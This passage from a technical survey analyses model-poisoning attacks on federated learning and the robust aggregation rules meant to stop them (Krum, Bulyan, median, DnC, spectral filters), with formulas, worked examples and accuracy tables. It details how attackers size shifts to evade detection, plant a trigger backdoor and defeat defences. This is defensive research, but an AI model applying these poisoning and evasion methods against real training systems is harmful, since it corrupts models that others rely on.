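$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so $s=26-24=2$ and $\Phi(z)=48/50=0.96$, which gives $z=1.75$.

This overstates how far the attacker can shift the values, because the two outlying clients must come from the 26 honest ones, not from all 50. One reviewer, in the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), restated the condition with $(n-f-s)/(n-f)$, which lowers $z$ to about 1.43. At $z = 1.75$, only about one of the 26 honest values is expected to lie farther out. If the honest values are independent and normally distributed, two or more lie that far out in only about 28% of parameters.

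The experiments used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. This gives $s=14$ and $\Phi(z)=37/51\approx0.73$, so $z$ is about 0.6 under the original formula and about 0.36 under the reviewer's version. Yet Baruch and colleagues tested $z=1.5$ on MNIST and $z=1.0$ on CIFAR-10. They describe 1.5 as leaving a margin below 1.75 for estimation errors, but 1.75 applies to an attacker who controls almost half the clients.

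The larger shifts could still work because an attacker doesn't need to control the median. A malicious value near the median is included in the average and shifts it. Bulyan also increases the share of malicious updates before it trims. It selects 27 of the 51 updates, and if these include all 12 malicious ones, only 15 are honest. The attacker then needs two honest values farther out than its own, which allows a $z$ of 1.45 by the original formula and 1.11 by the corrected one.

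Later researchers have often treated $z$ as a setting to tune. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the value computed from client counts was ineffective in a test with a small, fixed group of clients, and uses a value slightly above 1.0. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) searches for the most damaging value at every step.

### Why the same update passes Krum

Suppose the honest values for every parameter have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma$ apart, while the malicious update is about $\sqrt{(1+z^2)\,d}\,\sigma$ from an honest one. If $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Krum could then select the malicious update even if only one client is malicious.

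Attackers can make a larger shift if they all send the same update. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores about $37\times2=74$, in units of $d\sigma^2$. A malicious update has 11 copies at distance zero and 26 honest neighbours, so at $z=1$ it scores $26\times2=52$. The two scores are equal at about $z=1.36$.

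Real updates do not follow this calculation exactly, since Krum still selected the malicious update at 1.5 in the MNIST test. Baruch and colleagues relied on experiments and did not prove that the attack gets past Krum. Bulyan builds its selection set by running Krum repeatedly, so the malicious copies can enter the set one after another.

### Why plain averaging did best

In the main CIFAR-10 test, about 20% of the 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The next table gives the accuracy loss relative to the 59.6% reached without an attack, so a 66% loss leaves an accuracy of about 20%. The middle column gives the calculated shift in each rule's result in one round. The calculation assumes that ten clients are malicious, honest values are normally distributed, Krum selects a malicious update, and Bulyan's selection set includes all ten malicious updates.

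| Aggregation rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% |
| Mean | 0.2 | 28% |

The order is the same in both columns. Krum's final accuracy is also close to the 20.9% the model reached when every client shifted its values by one standard deviation, which suggests that Krum applied a malicious update in most rounds.

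The mean did best because it dilutes 10 malicious values with 41 honest ones. The trimmed mean discards honest values, mostly on the side away from the attackers, and keeps the malicious values because they lie close to the median. Bulyan trims a smaller set in the same way, and the attackers have a larger share of that set.

The mean is still unsafe because one client can set it to any value. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could use one client to send a huge update and the others to send small shifts. The huge update would ruin a plain mean. A server using a robust rule would discard that update but remain exposed to the small shifts.

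The rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under Krum fell by 33% when only 5% of clients were malicious.

These were small networks, and a normal accuracy of 59.6% is low for CIFAR-10. A second NeurIPS reviewer objected that the evaluation was unclear about whether the 12 attackers could see the honest updates. If they could, the tests would not support the claim that an attacker needs only its own clients' data.

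### A backdoor inside the same range

Baruch and colleagues also used the permitted range to plant a backdoor. The attacker starts from the estimated mean $\mu$ and trains a model on triggered inputs with a loss of the form

$$\alpha\,\text{Loss}_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{w'_k-\mu_k}{z\,\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $w'_k$ is the malicious value for parameter $k$. The second term is small while a parameter stays within $z$ standard deviations of the mean, and grows quickly outside that range. Parameters on which honest clients disagree can therefore move farther. After training, the attacker moves any value that is still outside $\mu_k\pm z\sigma_k$ back to the edge of the range, and all malicious clients send the result.

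The trigger was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the upper-left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to assign every image with it to class 0. Baruch and colleagues set both $z$ and $\alpha$ to 0.2, with 12 malicious clients among 51. The table gives the accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate on triggered ones, in per cent.

| Aggregation rule | Clean, MNIST | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Triggered, MNIST | Triggered, CIFAR-10 |
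|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Mean | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to plant the backdoor under all three robust rules. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and by four to eight points on CIFAR-10. A server operator who had never trained the model without an attack might not notice the drop on CIFAR-10.

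The mean again appears safest. Its 7.3% backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 is no higher than we would expect from a model that ignores the square, since a tenth of the images belong to class 0. But this result depends on the attacker's settings. When Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked on every triggered image under the mean, with a clean accuracy of 95.6%.

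### Reversing the direction of the step

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, found a related weakness in what the proofs for robust rules guarantee. These proofs limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient $g$. For the loss to fall, the result must also point in roughly the right direction, so its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative on average:

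$$\langle g, A\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k A_k \ge 0$$

Near an optimum, the gradient is small compared with the sampling noise, so a result can lie within the guaranteed distance of $g$ and still point away from it.

Their attack, inner product manipulation, makes every malicious client send $-\varepsilon\,\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. Two of their one-parameter examples illustrate the effect:

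- **Median.** Three honest clients send $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two malicious clients send $-4$ and $-2$. The median is $-0.1$, which has the wrong sign.
- **Krum.** Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, whose average is about 0.22. Three malicious clients send $-0.1$. Each malicious value scores 0.0244, while the best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs $-0.1$.

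The median is most vulnerable to a large $\varepsilon$, because the attacker wants the malicious values to lie beyond every honest one. An attack on Krum requires a small $\varepsilon$, which keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones.

Xie and colleagues proved that the attack can reverse the median's expected direction when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by just one and every parameter of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With 13 honest clients and 12 malicious ones, this bound is about $0.29\sigma$. They proved a similar result for Krum when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by three and the noise is moderate. The Krum result requires more than 20 honest clients for $\varepsilon=1$ and more than 52 for $\varepsilon=0.5$.

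The attack also worked on Krum with fewer clients than the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, Krum failed when $\varepsilon$ was small or equal to 1, but withstood $\varepsilon=10$. The median, with 12 malicious clients, failed for positive values of $\varepsilon$ and made no progress even at $\varepsilon=0$, when the attackers sent zeros. These tests used nearly the largest share of attackers that each rule can tolerate.

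A plain average would still point in the right direction under the small version of the attack. With 14 honest clients, 11 malicious ones and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average is about $0.52\,\bar g$, so training takes steps of about half the normal length. The average reverses direction only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $14/11$, or about 1.27.

Xie and colleagues explain why earlier tests missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against reversed gradients, but made them so large that they were easy to reject. Yin and colleagues tested the median against label flipping, which probably produces values on both sides of the honest ones, so the effects partly cancel.

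*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation as the honest average plus a multiple of a chosen direction. That direction is the negated vector of standard deviations for Little Is Enough and the negated average gradient for inner product manipulation.

### Why the server needs a memory

Small shifts do so much damage because they accumulate. A constant shift of $0.5\sigma$ adds up to $50\sigma$ over 100 rounds of equal steps. Independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ partly cancels and adds up to only about $10\sigma$.

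A server that treats each round separately cannot use this difference. It cannot tell whether the same client is wrong in the same direction every round or different honest clients happen to be wrong in turn. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this into a lower bound. It covers any method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' identities in every round, which includes Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

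$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{V}{\mu}$$

where $V$ is the variance of one client's gradient, summed over all parameters, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. More rounds of training do not remove this error.

The theorem requires the number of attackers to grow slowly with the number of rounds, reaching about 32 for 1,000 rounds. It is also a worst-case result, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) cautions against reading it as proof that methods without memory fail on every problem.

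### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each client send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of its latest gradient. In round $t$, client $i$ computes

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

and the server applies a robust rule to the momentums. With $\beta=0.9$, each momentum averages over roughly the last ten rounds, and with $\beta=0.99$ over roughly the last hundred.

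If a client's noise is independent from round to round, averaging eventually multiplies its variance by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. The standard deviation falls to 23% of its former value at $\beta=0.9$ and to 7% at $\beta=0.99$. A malicious shift of 1.5 old standard deviations is then 6.5 new standard deviations from the honest mean at $\beta=0.9$ and 21 at $\beta=0.99$. The attacker can hide again by making the shift smaller, but a smaller shift does less damage.

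Karimireddy and colleagues combine this with centred clipping, the rule that shortens updates far from a guess at the average. The server uses its own result from the previous round as the guess, which gives it a second source of memory. If $v$ is that guess and $\tau$ the maximum length, the new result is

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right)$$

In this single step, $f$ attackers contribute at most $f\tau/n$ to the movement away from $v$, whatever they send. Momentum brings honest updates closer together, so the server can choose a smaller $\tau$.

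With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds falls at least as fast as the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)}$$

so training can approach a point where the gradient is zero, even though the attackers slow it down. For centred clipping, the proof covers attackers making up at most about 10% of clients.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues extend the result to several other rules, including the trimmed mean, the median and a variant of Krum, for any $f$ below $n/2$. They show that honest clients' momentums move closer together as training proceeds. However, a larger $\beta$ also gives more weight to old gradients, computed before the model moved, so the momentums can drift from the current gradient. Their proof balances the two effects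 by raising $\beta$ as the step size shrinks.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in most tests, and 11 were malicious in the tests of inner product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule they tested, and centred clipping performed very close to training without an attack against both Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation.

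Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested both attacks, with five malicious clients out of 25 on CIFAR-10 and five out of 15 on MNIST. At $\beta=0.99$, the rules covered by their theorem gave similar accuracy with and without an attack, while at $\beta=0$ Little Is Enough visibly reduced accuracy. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 also protected centred clipping against Little Is Enough but made it much worse against label flipping. Centred clipping could still perform well at other values, such as 0.9.

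An attacker can also adapt to the new rule. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on centred clipping that also gets past other robust rules. The paper reports that the attack reduced test accuracy by up to 33% in the cases most favourable to the attacker.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume that the same clients remain malicious throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the attacker can control different clients in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. Xie and colleagues allow this kind of attack, and in their experiments they replaced a randomly chosen set of gradients in each iteration. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities. Registration would not help when a server samples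 phones from a huge population, because a phone that takes part only once has no history to average.

The proofs for momentum also assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Momentum reduces the differences between clients caused by random sampling, but differences caused by their data distributions remain however long the averaging runs. A lemma in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the spread of honest momentums with a noise term, multiplied by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, and a heterogeneity term that $\beta$ does not reduce.

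Suppose the noise in one parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and the clients' true gradients differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their total spread is $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$ without momentum and about 0.51 with momentum at $\beta=0.99$. If the clients had identical data, the same momentum would reduce the spread to 0.07. The attacker can therefore still hide shifts almost half as large as it could without momentum, and it can do so in every round.

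Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, derive matching upper and lower bounds and conclude that momentum reduces the error due to noise but does not remove the error floor set by heterogeneity. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the variance of a client's estimate compared with applying it once when the averaging is long. With heterogeneous data, its guarantee still reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum.

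## Min-Max, Min-Sum and attacks on spectral filters

Little Is Enough calculates the size of its shift from the number of clients, and the attack of Fang and colleagues on Krum halves its shift until Krum accepts it. Both can stop well short of what the server would let through. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a more thorough search. In their framework, every malicious client sends

$$g' = \bar g + \gamma\,p$$

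where $\bar g$ is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, $p$ is a harmful direction, and $\gamma$ is the size of the step in that direction. Optimising $p$ and $\gamma$ together is too hard, because most robust rules are not differentiable and the attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker therefore fixes $p$ and looks for the most damaging $\gamma$, which for most rules is the largest one the server accepts.

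### Choosing the direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions, each used in an earlier attack: the inverse unit vector, $-\bar g/\|\bar g\|$, as in inner product manipulation; the inverse standard deviation, as in Little Is Enough; and the inverse sign, $-\text{sign}(\bar g)$, as in Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum.

The choice of perturbation direction greatly affects the damage, and the best direction depends on the task. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the inverse standard deviation reduced the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the inverse sign and 14.2 for the inverse unit vector. Against Krum on MNIST, the inverse sign reduced accuracy by 24.1 points, while the inverse unit vector raised it by 4.7.

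The attacker can find the best direction by simulating the attack. An attacker that controls 20 clients treats them as honest, adds four simulated attackers, and trains its own small model with each direction in turn. In the experiments, the direction that did the most damage in simulation also did the most damage in the real training run.

### Searching for the largest step

The search starts from a large $\gamma$. If the resulting update fails the test, the attacker lowers $\gamma$; if it passes, the attacker records the value and tries a larger one. Each adjustment is half the size of the one before, so the search closes in on the largest $\gamma$ that passes. If that value is 1.98 and the attacker starts at 3, it tries 2.25, 1.88, 2.06 and 1.97, and continues until the changes are negligible. The halving method of Fang and colleagues would stop at 1.5.

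As printed, the algorithm can change its starting value by at most half, so it finds the limit only if that value is less than twice the limit.

An attacker who knows the server's rule can use the rule itself as the test:

- For Krum, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still outputs the malicious update.
- For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which all $f$ malicious updates enter the selection set. It uses the same test for adaptive federated averaging, the rule that compares each update's direction with a weighted average.
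- For the trimmed mean and the median, which have no selection set, it directly maximises the distance between the server's result and $\bar g$.

### Two attacks that need no rule

Because a server may keep its aggregation rule secret, the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks replace the rule with a general test of whether the malicious update lies close enough to the honest ones.

Min-Max requires that the malicious update be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

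$$\max_i\|g'-g_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

Suppose three honest clients send $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Their average is about $(0.67,0.67)$, and the inverse unit vector points towards the lower left. The two most distant honest updates, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, are about 2.83 apart. The attacker can move its update in the inverse direction until it is 2.83 from both of them, which gives $\gamma\approx1.98$ and a malicious update of about $(-0.73,-0.73)$. If the server averages all four updates, each coordinate falls from 0.67 to 0.32, so a single attacker roughly halves the step while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

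Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i\|g'-g_i\|^2\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j\|g_i-g_j\|^2$$

Equivalently, the malicious update can be no farther from the honest average than the farthest honest update is. In the example, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are each about 1.49 from the average, so $\gamma\approx1.49$. The malicious update is then about $(-0.39,-0.39)$, and the average of all four updates is about $(0.40,0.40)$.

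Min-Max can be stricter than Min-Sum, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter test, as it is here. If the honest values of a single parameter are 0, 0, 0 and 4, an attacker pushing downwards can go no lower than 0 under Min-Max but can reach $-2$ under Min-Sum.

Min-Max and Min-Sum usually allow a larger shift than Little Is Enough. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the original formula for Little Is Enough gives a shift of about 0.47 standard deviations. If honest clients' noise is independent across many parameters, Min-Max and Min-Sum allow a shift of about one standard deviation in every parameter.

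### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The table gives results for AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Of the 50 clients, 20% were malicious. All clients had data from the same distribution, and the attacker knew the honest updates. The first column gives the accuracy without an attack, in per cent, and the others give the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Fang attack | Tailored attack | Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
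|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 66.8 | 7.0 | 47.0 | 5.9 | 31.5 | 16.9 |

The tailored attack did the most damage to every rule. Against each rule, at least one of the two attacks that need no knowledge of the rule also did more damage than the Fang attack, which was designed for particular rules.

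Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the differences between Min-Max and Min-Sum to how far each attack shifts its malicious updates. Krum is more likely to select the Min-Sum update because it usually lies closer to the honest ones. When a rule averages several updates, Min-Max can do more harm because its shift is larger, even if fewer malicious updates get through.

The attacks did most of their damage even when the attacker could not see the honest updates. With only its own clients' clean data, the attacker still reduced accuracy by 45.0 points using the tailored attack on the trimmed mean. Krum was sometimes an exception, because the attacker has to get one particular update selected. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, the drop in accuracy under Krum fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker could not see the honest updates.

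The attacks were weaker on easier tasks and when fewer clients took part in each round. On MNIST, the tailored attack lowered accuracy under the median by only 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0 when the server picked 10 of the 50 clients in each round, because many rounds included few malicious clients.

The framework also led to a simple attack on the validation-based defences of Fang and colleagues, which compare the aggregated model with and without each client. The attackers all send enormous updates. Whichever client the server leaves out, the robust rule used in the comparison discards the remaining attackers' updates, so every client appears about equally harmless. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 11.9%. However, updates this large should do such damage only if the server then takes a plain average of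 the updates it keeps. Fang and colleagues applied the robust rule again instead, which would probably discard the attackers' updates.

### Divide-and-Conquer

An attacker's shift can hide in the total distances that Krum and Bulyan compare, even if every malicious client moves in the same direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore proposed Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), a spectral filter, which looks for the single direction along which the updates vary most:

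1. Pick $b$ of the $d$ parameters at random and ignore the rest.
2. Subtract the average update from every update.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
4. Score each update by its squared distance from the average along $v$, which is $\langle g_i-\mu,\,v\rangle^2$, where $\mu$ is the average of all received updates.
5. Discard the updates with the highest scores, usually $f$ of them.

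The server can repeat this with new random parameters and average only the updates it keeps every time. The main experiments used one repetition and 10,000 parameters.

In the earlier example, DnC catches the Min-Max update. With $(-0.73,-0.73)$ included, the total squared spread is 4.27 along the diagonal from lower left to upper right and 4.00 along the other diagonal. The server therefore scores updates along the first diagonal, where the malicious update scores 2.20 and no honest update scores above 0.93.

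The smaller Min-Sum shift passes the filter. With $(-0.39,-0.39)$, the spread along the first diagonal is only 3.00, so the server scores updates along the other diagonal. The malicious update scores zero, and the server discards one of the honest updates at $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$.

A shared shift is easier to detect in a large model. In the earlier model with a million parameters, honest values have a standard deviation of 0.01. If 20 of 100 clients make the same shift of total length 10, spread over all parameters, a random sample of 10,000 parameters contains a shift of length 1, which adds a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times1^2=0.16$ in its direction. Among the honest updates, chance would produce a variance of at most about 0.012 in any direction. The attackers' direction therefore stands out clearly, although their distances look normal.

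Because DnC checks only a sample of parameters, attackers can also evade it by putting their whole shift into one parameter. A sample of 10,000 parameters from a million misses that parameter 99% of the time, and DnC then places no limit on the size of the change.

The theory behind DnC compares the distance between the honest and malicious averages with $\sigma$, an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. A threshold on the score can separate most of the malicious updates from most of the honest ones if

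$$\|\mu_{\text{honest}}-\mu_{\text{malicious}}\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{f/n}$$

With 20% malicious clients, the two averages must be about $5.5\sigma$ apart. Attackers who stay closer may avoid detection, but they do less harm.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against the earlier attacks and a new one that looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which DnC keeps all $f$ malicious updates. The attacker knew the algorithm and the honest updates, but not which parameters the server would sample. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the strongest attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points under DnC and by 36.8 under the best earlier rule. With VGG11, a larger image classifier, the losses were 6.3 and 32.5 points. On MNIST, DnC lowered the loss in accuracy only slightly, from 2.5 points to 1.9.

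All those clients had data from the same distribution. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, DnC failed against Min-Sum when the attacker knew the honest updates, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 7.3%. Min-Max lowered accuracy by only 13.8 points. Honest clients' updates differ from one another in many directions, so the direction of greatest variance may not be that of the malicious updates. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points.

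DnC performed much worse when combined with resampling, a forerunner of bucketing. Min-Max then lowered accuracy by 79.1 points, even when the attacker did not know the honest updates. Like bucketing, resampling mixes updates, which spreads the malicious ones among more of the server's inputs.

### HiDRA and the cost of a strong guarantee

DnC discards a set number of updates, whereas other spectral filters keep discarding or down-weighting updates until the variance in every direction is at most a threshold $\xi$. The server estimates $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction, and sets $\xi$ to some multiple of $\sigma_{\max}^2$. Whenever the variance in some direction exceeds $\xi$, the server reduces the weight of the updates farthest out in that direction.

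Spectral filters have a much stronger guarantee than rules that treat each parameter separately. If two sets share most of their members and neither varies much in any direction, their averages must be close. The filter's error is therefore at most on the order of $\sqrt{f/n}\;\sigma_{\max}$. The bound for the median or trimmed mean is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

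Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, built an attack called HiDRA that reaches this limit. It fits the same framework, with the inverse unit vector as its direction. The attacker doesn't need to search for $\gamma$, because a formula gives the step that brings the variance just up to the threshold:

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\xi-\sigma_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac fn$$

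With 20% malicious clients and the threshold from earlier implementations, $\xi=\sqrt{20}\,\sigma_{\max}^2$, $\gamma$ is about $4.5\,\sigma_{\max}$. The filter removes nothing, and the average moves by $0.2\times4.5\,\sigma_{\max}\approx0.9\,\sigma_{\max}$. This error is modest and does not break the guarantee.

The serious damage comes from how servers run these filters in practice. Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes on the order of $d^3$ steps. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, a million parameters would take almost five years. Implementations therefore cut each update into chunks, often of 1,000 parameters, and filter each chunk separately.

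The attacker can then shift every chunk by the full permitted amount. The squared errors of the chunks add up, so the total error across $c$ chunks is $\sqrt c$ times the error in one chunk. A model with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so its total error is about 41 times as large. This brings back the factor of $\sqrt d$ that the filter was supposed to remove.

Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA on two such filters, called Filtering and No-Regret, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and data from one distribution. Under Filtering, HiDRA lowered accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points. Under No-Regret, HiDRA lowered accuracy by the same amounts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the filter was too slow to test on CIFAR-10.

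Even an attacker who saw only its own clients' data lowered accuracy under Filtering by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 26 on CIFAR-10. Attackers with full knowledge who made up 5% of clients lowered accuracy by more than 70 points on Fashion-MNIST.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that faster code will not easily solve the problem. They construct a family of inputs for which the approximate direction of greatest variance can be found from a strongly robust rule's output with little extra work. A fast, strongly robust rule would therefore also provide a fast way to find that direction for those inputs.

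However, the amount of computation depends heavily on the number of clients. According to the paper, approximate methods take about $n^2d$ steps. For 100 clients and a million parameters, this is ten billion steps, compared with a billion billion for $d^3$. A server with few clients may therefore be able to filter the whole model at once.

It would gain less than the guarantee suggests, because $\sigma_{\max}$ can grow with the number of parameters. Among 100 honest clients in the million-parameter example, chance alone makes $\sigma_{\max}$ about 1, a hundred times the standard deviation of any single parameter. If the server sets its thresholds from this actual spread, the formula allows HiDRA to move the average by about 0.9 when the server filters the whole model and about 1.2 when it uses chunks of 1,000. Chunking makes little difference in this case, and most of the error comes from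 having so few clients for so many parameters.

HiDRA is not designed to evade every defence. All the attackers make the same shift, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised filter could recognise it. They did not test DnC, which examines a random sample of parameters instead of every chunk and has no variance threshold for the attacker to stay below. They suggest randomised defences as one topic for further work.

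### Hiding an attack in a small subnetwork

Two papers at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tested new attacks on DnC and many other rules. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, start from the observation that some parameters matter much more than others, so changing all of them makes an attack more visible than it needs to be. Their method takes an existing attack and confines it to a small part of the network, which they call a pill:

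1. Choose a random neuron in the first layer. In each later layer, choose the neuron with the strongest connections from those already chosen. The result is a chain with one neuron per layer, or one channel in an image-processing layer, which widens to one neuron per class in the last two layers.
2. Run an existing attack, such as Min-Max, but keep only its changes to the pill's parameters.
3. Train the malicious clients normally, average their clean updates, and insert the poisoned pill into that average. Gradually reduce the connections between the pill and the rest of the network to zero, so that honest training interferes less with it.
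4. Rescale the pill and the clean part to bring the update's direction closer to an honest one, then rescale the whole update to reduce its distance from honest updates.

The method raised the error rate in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and aggregation rule on Fashion-MNIST, with 20% of 50 clients malicious and data from one distribution. But under plain averaging, reversing the sign of the updates gave an error of 94%, which fell to 67% when the attackers confined the change to a pill.

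The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for nine aggregation rules, including plain averaging. In this setup, 20% of the 30 clients are malicious and the data come from one distribution. FLTrust and FLAME compare the directions of updates, and FLDetector checks whether each client behaves consistently over time.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Min-Max | Min-Max in a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
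| Mean | 48% | 45% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 48% | 50% | 71% |
| Multi-Krum | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 46% | 50% | 77% |
| Median | 55% | 57% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 46% | 64% |
| DnC | 44% | 51% | 54% |
| FLDetector | 49% | 52% | 90% |
| FLAME | 49% | 52% | 81% |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method gets past all nine rules, but its effect on DnC was small. DnC had the lowest error of the nine against all four attacks they enhanced, with both identical and heterogeneous data distributions. Its low error is surprising because the random sample of parameters it checks could easily miss much of a small subnetwork.

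The models were also weak, classifying only about half the images correctly even without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack increased error about half as much on average with 10% malicious clients as with 20%. Guo and colleagues also report that a defence combining distance and cosine similarity did not stop their attack, even though the defence was designed with full knowledge of it.

### Moving along the acceptance boundary

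In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, presented at the same conference, Zhao, Shi and colleagues introduced BAPerturb, an attack that starts from updates the server would probably accept. They describe every defence as a boundary around acceptable updates. Hard boundaries, such as those of Krum and DnC, keep or reject each update, while softer ones reduce the influence of suspicious updates.

For a hard boundary, the attacker uses the server's previous update as the centre $c$ and looks for malicious updates $g_i$ that minimise

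$$\sum_{i=1}^{f}\Big(1-\cos(g_i,c)+\lambda\,\|g_i-c\|\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of distance relative to angle. Each update must stay within a chosen angle of the centre but at least a distance $M$ away from it. The objective pulls the updates towards the centre, while the minimum distance keeps them off it. For softer boundaries, the attacker picks updates near a chosen level of similarity or trust. In every case, it then flips the signs of some parameters and adjusts the proportion from round to round, so that small deviations build up.

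The printed algorithm leaves some of this unclear because it adds the cosine, a single number, to a vector where the formula requires the cosine's gradient.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack and six earlier ones against 13 aggregation rules on heterogeneous data. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 clients, with 10% taking part in each round. The table gives the final error rates for eight of the rules.

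| Aggregation rule | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Median | 11% | 75% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| DnC | 23% | 15% | 85% |
| FoolsGold | 12% | 12% | 90% |
| FLAME | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| RoseAgg | 32% | 42% | 20% |

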